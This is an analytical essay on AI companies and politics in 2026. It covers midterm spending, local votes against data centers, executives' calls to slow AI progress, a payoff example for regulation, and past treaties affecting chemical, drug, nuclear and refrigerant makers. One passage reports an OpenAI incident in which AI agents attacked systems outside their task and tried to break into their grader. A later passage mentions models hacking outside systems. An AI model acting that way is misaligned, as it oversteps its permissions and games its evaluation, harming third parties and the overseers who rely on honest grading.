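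Donors can make their record look better by supporting candidates who would have won anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this for Fairshake, which advertised 86 wins in 93 races. It won all 74 races where its candidate was favored, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. The cryptocurrency industry also spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate, but he won. White thinks this will weaken the industry, because much of its power in Congress came from legislators' fear of it.

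Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress and flipped more than 40 House seats. Most of the candidates whom the industry's critics attacked were Republicans, who were likely to do badly anyway, so the results don't show that voters chose candidates mainly for their views on AI.

Public First's results suggest that party mattered more than AI money. The network supported candidates from both parties on much the same platform. Four of its Democrats won, but Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska was its only Republican to win, and four others lost. In one Florida district, it supported a Republican who lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat backed by Leading the Future.

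Poll results are consistent with this. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) cites a poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice. Higher percentages named other issues, including corruption and the cost of living. Still, the elections show that AI money could not get its candidates elected in a bad year, and candidates may now be more reluctant to accept it.

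### Data centers and the missing jobs

AI companies employ few people for their revenue. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in 2026, or roughly 80 for every $1 billion of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Lockheed Martin had about 121,000 in 2024, or 1,700 for every $1 billion. A legislator who hurts Lockheed may put thousands of constituents out of work, but most members of Congress represent few or no Anthropic employees.

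Data centers are the industry's best candidate for a Rockwell-style network of local jobs. They are spread across the country, and construction unions often support them because building one takes many workers. But few of the jobs last. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that about 1,500 people were building OpenAI's first Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, and that it would need only about 100 full-time workers once finished.

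To many neighbors, data centers seem to do more harm than good. On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, and the industry lost 40 of them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Its one win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Voters worried about water, electricity, land and noise, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Ohio had 21 of the measures. Four of its towns banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, and several others banned all data centers.

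Opponents are most likely to get a measure on the ballot where they are already strong, so these places may not be typical. Some of the votes were also only advisory. But state and national polls show similar hostility. Trapnell cites an October poll in which 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new construction. Rouhandeh (2026) reports in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* that seven in ten Americans oppose data centers where they live.

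Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that newly elected Texas senator James Talarico wants to end a sales tax exemption for data centers that could cost the state about $3.3 billion. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had called for a moratorium on construction until legislators could pass restrictions. In Washington, Senator Ed Markey said that technology executives would have to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas", according to Stanciuc.

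Towns fought to keep weapons plants open because their residents worked there, but many towns now fight new data centers, at least at first, because the centers would not employ their residents.

This could change once a data center is running and paying taxes. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers, gets more than a third of its tax revenue from them. Thorpe's argument about dependence would then apply to the local budget instead of the payroll. Such a county would resist any measure that left its data centers idle, but it would have little reason to oppose a cap on training if the same buildings could still serve customers.

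Opposing data centers is also different from supporting limits on AI. A family that objects to its electricity bill may have no opinion about superintelligence, and would be satisfied if the company built its own power plant or moved to the next state. Still, both groups want to slow construction, and they can ally in Congress for different reasons.

### Could users become a constituency?

Almost no voters used the B-1 bomber in their jobs, whereas OpenAI reported in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. Many businesses have since built AI models into their own products. In principle, these users and businesses could defend an AI company far more effectively than its staff could.

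Technology companies have enlisted their customers to lobby government. In 2015 New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed to cap the number of cars driving for Uber. Uber added a feature to its app that showed customers the long waits they could expect under the cap and urged them to complain to the city. The mayor dropped the plan within days. The city adopted a cap in 2018, after public opinion had turned against Uber.

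TikTok was less successful when it urged its users in March 2024 to call Congress about a bill that would ban the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. So many people called that some offices could not cope. A House committee approved the bill 50 to 0 the same day, and several members saw the calls as proof of the app's power. The law took effect in January 2025, but President Trump chose not to enforce it. TikTok's popularity probably helped the company more with the president than with Congress.

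AI users do not seem to have mounted a comparable campaign against a limit. The nearest consumer case was a protest against an AI company, OpenAI. When it replaced its GPT-4o model with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained that it restored the older model for paying customers within days. People had become attached to a model they already had, which again suggests that users would resist a recall more than a limit on new models.

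Business customers are better organized. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety precautions for the largest AI models. The investment firm Y Combinator organized a letter against it, which more than 100 startup founders signed. Few of them would ever train a model that large, but they feared the bill would discourage companies from releasing models that startups could build on. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but larger AI companies and several members of Congress had also opposed it, so the founders' influence is hard to separate from theirs. The security experts who protested against the June 2026 export order were also defending a tool they used, as well as the company that made it.

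Many people use AI and want the government to restrain it. In a 2025 Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group founded by Eric Schmidt, 80 percent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. Rouhandeh cites a CNN poll from September 2026 in which more than 75 percent expressed fears or concerns about the growth of AI. Respondents give up nothing by answering this way, and support might fall if a limit raised prices or took away a favorite product. For now, though, if an AI company asked its users to oppose a limit, many of them might support it instead.

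### Public votes and less visible decisions

The second lesson is that company pressure seldom decides a treaty's fate but shapes what the government buys alongside it. The Cold War record mostly supports the first half of this lesson. The Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2 and the INF Treaty by 93 to 5, margins that no contractor could have overcome. SALT II never came to a vote, mainly because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan while the Senate was considering it.

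There is also good evidence that weapons purchases accompanied the treaties. In 1972 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird told Congress that his support for the first US-Soviet agreements depended on funding for the Trident submarine and the B-1. In June 1979 Carter approved development of the MX missile less than two weeks before he signed SALT II. Contractors gained from both decisions, but that does not prove they arranged the purchases, since military leaders and hawkish senators had their own reasons to want the weapons.

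AI policy has shown a similar split between public votes and other decisions. In 2025 the industry's allies in Congress tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, and the Senate rejected the proposal by 99 votes to 1. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which gave the companies part of what they wanted. If Congress ever passes a limit on training, the companies will probably have more influence over its thresholds and exemptions than over whether it passes.

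The lesson is less reassuring for a treaty that lacks broad support. A treaty needs two-thirds of the senators who vote, so 34 opponents can always block it. Opinion on AI is beginning to divide by party. On Rouhandeh's scale, which runs from one (skeptic) to five (booster), Republicans in Congress average 3.64 on data centers and Democrats average 1.97. If that division spreads to limits on AI, most of the 34 could oppose the treaty out of party loyalty, and the companies would have to persuade only a few more.

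The third lesson's point about jobs does not carry over well to AI companies. Investment in AI has created large financial interests but few jobs of the kind that made a bomber hard to cancel, and new data centers have so far drawn more local opposition than support. Users may eventually provide the political support that jobs have not, most likely to defend products they already use.

AI donors also disagree in public about limits on their industry, which Cold War contractors rarely did. OpenAI's president and Anthropic's chief executive gave money to rival networks that fought over a seat in New York. A senator who votes to limit AI can therefore expect attacks from one part of the industry and support from another.

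## Why some AI companies ask for limits

In September 2026 the heads of three leading AI companies called for slower progress, and the president of the United States objected. This partly reversed the roles that people usually expect when they compare AI companies with defense contractors, in which industry resists limits and government imposes them.

### The calls to slow down

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly. A few days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

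Amodei had changed his mind for two reasons. Since about the summer, AI had been doing more and more of the work of building its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and he feared that it would move faster than people could understand or control. He was also alarmed by an incident at OpenAI, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system that graded their work. The damage was minimal, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet.

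Amodei's plan has three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, the kind of access its employees have, so they could check whether it kept its promises. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments. The United States and other democracies would also try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Training would continue, but companies would take longer to make each model safe. Amodei thought that an extra year or two before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger.

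ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes hopes for agreement between governments, starting with the easiest measure, a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons. Testing every advanced model before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement harder still. The article also reports a comparison between slower AI progress and the Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each country able to deter the other. In this comparison, AI developers are more like the superpowers, which could both be safer with fewer missiles, than like the contractors that built the missiles.

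Anthropic had asked for binding rules before. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a system modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Outside experts would test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. The September essay went further and proposed slowing the development of models as well as their release.

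Altman wrote that he agreed with Amodei and that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks (Gupta, 2026, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call to slow*). Elon Musk of xAI replied "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). Days before Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI had promised to support international rules on when development should slow or stop.

Meta dissented most clearly. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), which also reports that some technology leaders resented the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger.

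### A voluntary accord and talks with China

On September 29, Trump brought OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia to the White House, where they signed a one-page accord. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and refers vaguely to future laws. Amodei said it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

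Meta could sign because the accord did not require anyone to slow down. Since the text satisfies both Zuckerberg and Amodei, it is little help in predicting which companies would accept a real limit.

On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the United States and China alert each other to serious AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he kept export controls on chips out of the discussion. Chinese President Xi Jinping visited Washington from September 23 to 25. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed on a communication channel for incidents and a regular dialogue about AI. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation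 and competition* (2026).

The next round, in November, produced more discussion but no limit on development. Bessent expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, but *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue included no commitment to slow down. Two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, neither government had said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

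*Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI. Bessent said afterward that the two leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) also mentions an agreement on "minimum guardrails", a vague phrase. The United States had tightened its restrictions on chip exports just before the meeting.

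These talks most resemble the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1963, nine years before their first treaty limiting nuclear forces. A hotline can keep a misunderstanding from becoming a crisis, but it doesn't limit what either side builds.

### Why a company might want its rivals limited too

Suppose two equally strong companies each have to decide whether to race or slow down. If both race, each has an expected profit of $10 billion over several years (all figures are illustrative). If both slow down, each earns $9 billion, because some products arrive later. If only one slows down, it loses many customers and earns $3 billion, while its rival earns $16 billion.

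Racing also makes a serious accident more likely. An accident at one company would hurt both, through lost public trust and emergency regulation. Suppose that each company that races adds $4 billion to each company's expected losses. Subtracting these losses gives the following results.

| Illustrative profit after expected accident losses | B races | B slows down |
|---|---|---|
| A races | A: $2 billion; B: $2 billion | A: $12 billion; B: –$1 billion |
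| A slows down | A: –$1 billion; B: $12 billion | A: $9 billion; B: $9 billion |

Suppose two AI companies would earn $9 billion each if both slowed down and $2 billion each if both raced, but each would earn $3 billion more by racing, whatever the other did. Both would then race, even though they would earn more by slowing down together. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A mutual promise to slow down would not solve it, because each company would gain $3 billion by breaking the promise. But if a law imposed a $4 billion fine for racing, slowing down would be the better choice for both. A company that is racing can therefore sincerely ask the government to forbid racing.

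The result depends on how dangerous the companies think racing is. If each racing company added only $0.5 billion to both companies' expected losses, each would earn $9 billion whether both raced or both slowed down, and the law would gain them nothing. If they expected no accidents, the law would cost each company $1 billion. Executives may disagree about limits because they disagree about the danger. ABC News describes Zuckerberg's view of AI's future as more optimistic than that of his rivals who want to slow down, which fits this explanation, though he also has commercial reasons.

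The result would also change if a third company, such as a Chinese developer, was not bound by the law and kept racing. A and B could lose customers to it and would still face the danger it created. This gives Amodei a good commercial reason to want an agreement with China, in addition to his stated concern about safety.

An AI company has to match its rivals' models to keep its customers, so it can gain from a rule that holds everyone back. Rockwell had no comparable reason to want a treaty banning the B-1 bomber. The race a treaty could stop was between governments. Rockwell competed with other contractors for orders, but it did not have to build more bombers just because Boeing had built some. Under a ban, Rockwell would have lost the order, while everyone would have shared the benefit of a lower risk of war.

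### Testing sincerity by what it costs

A company can call for a slowdown without wanting one. A better test of its sincerity is whether it makes sacrifices that an insincere company would not make.

Embedded evaluators pass this test fairly well, because a company with more to hide would risk more by letting them in. They would have offices, badges and company laptops, so they might discover trade secrets or broken promises. By the end of November Anthropic had started working with such evaluators, according to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), and OpenAI had promised to admit them too. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal powers, whereas a company that volunteers for inspection can end it. He wants a law to make the arrangement compulsory.

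OpenAI's other sacrifice is harder to judge. In September, Altman said the company would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". Basu notes that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, so the delay did not leave it short of money. On the day of the White House accord, OpenAI launched products designed to make AI more independent. The New York Times reported the same day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

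On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first major stage of building a model. In the announcement, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he said the company wanted to better align the model with human intentions and protect it from theft. No incident had forced the decision. Amodei called the delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose half of it.

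Anthropic stopped general releases of new frontier models until it improved its filters against misuse. As an experiment, it promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, says the company is moving a significant number of researchers from that research to safety.

These measures probably hurt Anthropic somewhat, but less than the phrase "six-week delay" suggests, because it kept selling its existing models and doing smaller-scale research. It was also short of chips, so it could use any capacity the delay freed.

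The benefit to the world was much smaller than the cost to Anthropic might imply. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A small effect is plausible because rival companies kept working and Anthropic continued its own research. The estimate comes from a model of AI progress, so the exact number deserves little confidence, but it would have to be too low by a factor of ten for the postponement to reach even a month.

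The delay is therefore better evidence of Anthropic's motives than of its ability to make AI safer by acting alone. It also fits the payoff example, in which a company that slows down by itself gives something up and removes only its own part of the danger.

### Objections to taking the companies at their word

Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, which means turning public rules to a company's private benefit. A leading company has an obvious reason to support a rule that keeps every company in its current position. In his September essay, Amodei promised that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice commercial advantage, which mainly benefits companies that already have an advantage. The pattern of support partly fits the accusation. Anthropic and OpenAI are among the leaders, and Meta, which is trying to catch up, objected. But xAI is also trying to catch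 up, and Musk agreed with Amodei. His support is hard to interpret because SpaceX rents chips to Anthropic under a very large contract.

The details of Amodei's proposals count partly against the accusation. Mandatory tests would apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute, which would exempt most startups. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that a federal law should let states impose stricter rules in most areas, and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits. An established company that wanted shelter from competition and regulation would more likely ask for a single set of national rules and immunity. But Amodei also supports three bills meant to restrain China. They would hold back Anthropic's foreign competitors while barely burdening Anthropic, so his support for them is almost no evidence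 of whether he would accept limits on his own company.

Antitrust law gives companies a further reason to involve the government. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain trade, and a pact to delay better products could easily count as one. In 1969, the Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers, alleging that they had agreed not to compete in developing pollution controls. They settled by promising not to make such agreements. A concern for safety is not a reliable defense. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low bids would lead to dangerous structures.

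Companies may generally lobby together for a law, even one that would reduce competition among them. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Altman replied, in effect, that companies should not use this as an excuse, because OpenAI could work on safety without waiting for an antitrust exemption. He is right about measures that each company can adopt separately, such as embedded evaluators. An agreement on how fast to train new models is much legally riskier without a statute.

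The most damaging objection is that the companies asking for a slowdown are still racing. Anthropic's founding strategy, which Amodei calls the "Race to the Top", is to succeed commercially while behaving responsibly, so that rivals have to copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. He admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic is racing toward superintelligence and pushing others to race, while its safety standards are far too low. He adds that a company could set a good example from second place, and Amodei concedes in a footnote that this would work to some extent.

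On November 18, the day before Anthropic's stock market listing, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026), the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while trying to build it first. The organizers also cite Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The signers range from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The Center for AI Safety had counted more than 1,000 signatures by November 24.

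People with such different aims may have signed for different reasons, so the number of signatures matters less than the accusation. Anthropic's defenders could answer that a sincere company would keep racing until a law also bound its rivals, as in the payoff example. They could add that its training delay, announced 12 days later, was a modest unilateral pause. But an insincere company would also keep racing and ask for a law it did not expect to pass. The abandoned commitments are more informative, because Anthropic had promised to stop under certain conditions whatever its competitors did, and it withdrew that promise as competition intensified. It could also withdraw its voluntary measures of November.

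### What happens to support when a limit becomes binding

The forecast that AI companies will resist limits is too general to be useful. A better forecast would consider whether a limit covers a company's rivals, whether the company is ahead of them or behind, how dangerous its leaders think AI is, and whether the government might be the main obstacle. In the autumn of 2026, the Trump administration rejected measures stricter than those in the accord, although the heads of two of the leading companies said they wanted them.

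Supporting limits in general is easier than accepting a particular one. The closest example so far is the export order of June 2026, which took Anthropic's newest models off the market just as the company was asking for the government to be given the power to block dangerous models. Anthropic objected to the order. The objection was consistent with its proposal, which called for outside tests and safeguards against arbitrary decisions, because the order had neither. Still, almost any real limit will have flaws, and a company that loses billions of dollars to it will have good reason to find them.

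Amodei rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Anthropic would therefore presumably oppose a general pause like the one in Senator Sanders's bill. It would be more likely to support a rule that slowed all the leading American companies equally and let them keep selling their current models. Even then, it would probably argue about where to set the threshold, and its support might weaken if it fell behind or if its commitments to suppliers became harder to meet.

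OpenAI's support is less certain. Its chief executive endorses pacing, while its president has paid for election campaigns in favor of light regulation. Meta would probably resist any binding slowdown, and Nvidia would have reason to resist one that reduced demand for chips. Some companies have accepted binding treaties on their own products before, including makers of chemicals and of the refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer, but they had particular commercial reasons to do so.

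Representative Casar's proposed ban on AI that builds better AI may be the next test of AI companies' support for limits. Amodei's November essay includes a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement among its five principles for legislation, so the two men appear to want something similar. But such a limit would interfere with the research that Anthropic has told investors is central to its future. If Casar introduces a bill in the new Congress, Anthropic and OpenAI will have to say whether they support its wording.

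## Commercial industries that came under arms control and similar treaties

Other companies have had to decide whether to support the wording of a binding limit. Since the 1960s, governments have negotiated treaties that affected makers of chemicals, drugs, nuclear reactors and refrigerants. All four industries sold mainly to civilian customers, so in that respect they resemble AI companies more than Rockwell does. Their reactions depended on what each treaty required, what it would cost them, and what changes they could get.

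### Chemical makers and a treaty they helped to write

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. American chemical companies did not make such weapons, but some of the ingredients they made for medicines, pesticides and fire retardants could also be turned into weapons. The treaty therefore requires companies to report on these ingredients and allows international inspectors into private plants.

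The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), the record of a hearing held nine days before the Senate voted, contains very different estimates of the treaty's burden on business. William Reinsch of the Commerce Department expected about 2,000 plants to report. More than 90 percent of those would only have to fill in a three-page form with their location and approximate output. About 140 companies would have to report in more detail, and inspectors would make routine visits to about 40 commercial plants a year. Oil refineries, breweries and plastics makers were exempt. The committee's chairman, Jesse Helms, who opposed the treaty, said it would affect at least 3,000 businesses and perhaps 8,000.

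Companies worried more about trade secrets than about paperwork. Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical, a Texas company, feared that a visitor could copy a process after seeing the company's equipment layout and operating temperatures. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade group, at first shared many of these concerns. It spent nearly 20 years working with American negotiators and repeatedly tested the proposed inspections and forms.

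The association got most of what it wanted. Companies could help negotiate an agreement on what inspectors would see during routine inspections of their plants. If another country accused a plant of breaking the treaty and demanded an inspection at short notice, American officials would negotiate with the inspectors over which rooms and records to open, a procedure called managed access. The treaty also exempted small users of common chemicals from reporting by setting minimum quantities.

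Staying outside the treaty would also have cost the industry money, because members have to restrict trade in certain chemicals with non-members. The United States had insisted on this rule, but by 1997 it threatened American exporters, because the treaty was about to take effect whether or not the country joined. In a letter excerpted in FAS's *Business backs the CWC*, the association's president, Fred Webber, warned of losing "hundreds of millions in overseas sales". Clinton (1997), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, gave a similar figure. The industry exported about $60 billion a year, so the loss would have been less than 2 percent of exports. But the treaty required most companies only to fill out a three-page form, so even a modest loss was a good reason to support it.

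Opponents argued that large companies supported the treaty because they could afford to comply and their smaller competitors could not. Helms quoted Donald Rumsfeld, a former defense secretary, who called this ability a "sort of barrier to entry". Critics make a similar accusation against Anthropic when it asks for regulation. The argument against the treaty was weak in 1997, because most small businesses had little or nothing to report. About a third of the association's nearly 200 members had sales below $100 million, and the country's main small-business federation denied that it opposed the treaty.

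The industry was not unanimous. Kathleen Bailey, a researcher at a nuclear weapons laboratory, read the committee a critical letter from the president of Sterling Chemicals. Webber replied that another Sterling executive had signed the association's endorsement the day before.

Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) Ratification* (1997) records that the Senate approved the treaty on April 24 by 74 votes to 26, seven more than the 67 it needed. The association's support probably helped by weakening the claim that the treaty would ruin American business, but President Clinton also made concessions to hesitant senators. During the final negotiations, for example, he announced that the government would need a warrant to search a business against its will.

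Some of the American conditions weakened the treaty. The Senate barred inspectors from sending chemical samples to laboratories abroad, and a law passed in 1998 lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. Other countries could claim the same exceptions to hide a violation.

### Drug companies and the failed biological weapons protocol

In 1995 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol, or supplementary agreement, to add the inspections that the convention lacked. The protocol would have required countries to declare certain laboratories and factories, accept visits to some of them, and allow investigations of suspected violations.

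Drug and biotechnology companies had more secrets to protect than most chemical makers. Developing a drug in the 1990s took 10 years or more and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), in which the chief US negotiator, Donald Mahley, explained his government's position, gives two examples of what a competitor could learn from a factory. Its total capacity can reveal how much of a product the owner expects to sell, and the arrangement of ordinary equipment can reveal why the owner makes it more cheaply than others.

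The industry had also become more wary of inspections after the State Department mishandled a visit by Russian officials to a Pfizer plant in Indiana in February 1994. The visit took place under a separate agreement between Russia, the United States and Britain. The industry's main trade group, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, accepted annual declarations and investigations of suspected violations but objected to routine visits to plants not suspected of violations.

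The negotiators put several protections for company secrets into the draft, but Mahley said they were insufficient. On July 25, 2001, he announced that the United States could not support the protocol, even with changes. In *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, Whitehair and Brugger describe the end of the six-year talks.

Most of Mahley's reasons for opposing the protocol concerned the government's own interests rather than the drug industry's. He argued first that inspections would not catch cheats. Only a limited number of factories can make the main ingredients of chemical weapons, and those factories need recognizable equipment to handle toxic and corrosive materials. By contrast, thousands or even tens of thousands of American sites could be relevant to biological weapons, and the list changed constantly. Inspectors would see a nearly random sample of relevant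 sites, mostly in countries unlikely to be building weapons.

The government also wanted to protect its research on defenses against biological weapons, the largest such program any participant had described. Six weeks after Mahley's speech, the New York Times revealed that some of this research was secret and legally questionable. The Pentagon had built a small germ factory from commercial equipment to see whether a terrorist could do the same, and the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. Officials who knew about these projects had reason to dislike inspections, regardless of Pfizer's position. Mahley also objected that some countries wanted the protocol to end existing export controls on biological materials.

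Analysts still disagree about whether the United States was right to reject the protocol. *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) calls the decision a huge mistake. *The BWC Protocol* (Ward, 2004) argues that the talks would have reached an impasse anyway, because some countries had wanted all along to weaken the convention.

The companies may have done more damage indirectly, by asking for limits on what inspectors could see. Those limits made it easier to argue that inspectors would see too little. Daley fears the same vicious circle for inspections of data centers. But Mahley said that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not have produced accurate and complete information. If he was right, the protocol would have failed even if drug companies had accepted more intrusive inspections.

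The drug companies also never had to choose, as chemical exporters did in 1997, between accepting a treaty and losing sales by staying outside it. The negotiators worked by consensus, so there would be no protocol if the United States refused.

### Nuclear companies and the limits on inspectors

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that nobody has diverted nuclear material to a bomb. They may still build and export nuclear power plants, so the treaty did not threaten the main business of reactor makers.

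West German companies and politicians nevertheless objected strongly, because the treaty did not require inspections in the five countries that already had nuclear weapons. A West German reactor builder would have to admit foreign inspectors, who might copy its designs or interrupt its work, while its American and British competitors would not. In December 1967, President Lyndon Johnson tried to remove this objection by offering to open American civilian nuclear plants to the IAEA, and Britain made a similar offer. These inspections were meant to put competitors on more equal terms, not to detect bomb-making, which the United States was doing openly elsewhere.

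West Germany also belonged to Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, which had its own inspectors. Its members did not want the IAEA to repeat those inspections. The IAEA's bulletin reported in 1973 that these countries had signed the treaty but refused to ratify it until they had a satisfactory inspection agreement. Their bargaining position was strong because the agreement would cover more than half of the nuclear power plants in countries without nuclear weapons. The two sides settled the text in seven rounds of talks between November 1971 and July 1972.

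By then the IAEA had a model agreement for all such countries, INFCIRC/153, which met many of the industrial countries' demands. East Germany's agreement, printed in its official gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1972), follows the model's wording. It requires the IAEA to monitor the flow of nuclear material with instruments at "certain strategic points", so inspectors would not normally need to roam through a plant. It also requires inspectors to minimize disturbance and protect industrial secrets.

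The model also limited the time inspectors could spend on routine visits. It allowed one-sixth of a person-year, or 50 days of one inspector's work, for an ordinary reactor. For a plant that handled plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, the usual maximum was 30 × √E inspector-days a year, where E is the amount of material in "effective kilograms", a unit that gives more weight to material closer to weapons grade. A plant with 400 effective kilograms could receive up to 600 inspector-days (30 × 20), and one with 1,600 could receive up to 1,200 (30 × 40), so the limit only doubled for a company that built a plant four times as large.

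In a further concession, the IAEA agreed to use the findings of Euratom's own inspectors. West Germany could not have avoided the IAEA entirely by refusing the treaty, because it imported enriched uranium, and NPT members may export nuclear material to countries without nuclear weapons only under safeguards. It ratified the treaty in May 1975. The next month it agreed to supply Brazil with up to eight reactors, along with technology for enriching uranium and extracting plutonium, so the treaty had not ruined its export business.

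In practice, inspectors kept to the sites a country had declared, which turned out to be a serious weakness. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, former IAEA inspectors said publicly that they could check only declared material and sites. *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years* argues that they had misunderstood the agreement, which gave the IAEA the right and the duty to make sure that safeguards covered all nuclear material. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons program. In 1997 the IAEA adopted an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access in countries that choose to accept it.

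The protections for industry only partly caused this failure. A rule against copying a reactor design does not stop anyone from looking for a hidden enrichment plant. But the negotiators had spent so much effort restraining inspectors at known plants that unknown ones were easy to forget.

### DuPont and the end of CFCs

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is an environmental treaty, and nobody regarded the chemicals it controls as weapons. It is still a useful comparison because it restricted a commercial product itself rather than a rare misuse of it.

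Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, nontoxic gases used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and insulating foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer with nearly a quarter of the world's capacity, promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. In the meantime, however, it fought regulation by emphasizing scientific uncertainty and the cost to the economy.

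DuPont lost the first fight over CFCs when the US government banned most CFC sprays in the late 1970s, after consumers had turned against them. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe 1997) reports that American makers lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market, while European competitors continued to sell CFCs for sprays. The American companies had too many factories, and for more than a decade they could not raise prices faster than inflation.

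DuPont had also been looking for CFC substitutes. It spent about $70 million on this research in the second half of the 1970s, according to *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005). It stopped the funding in the early 1980s because the substitutes cost more and customers would not buy them while CFCs were still available.

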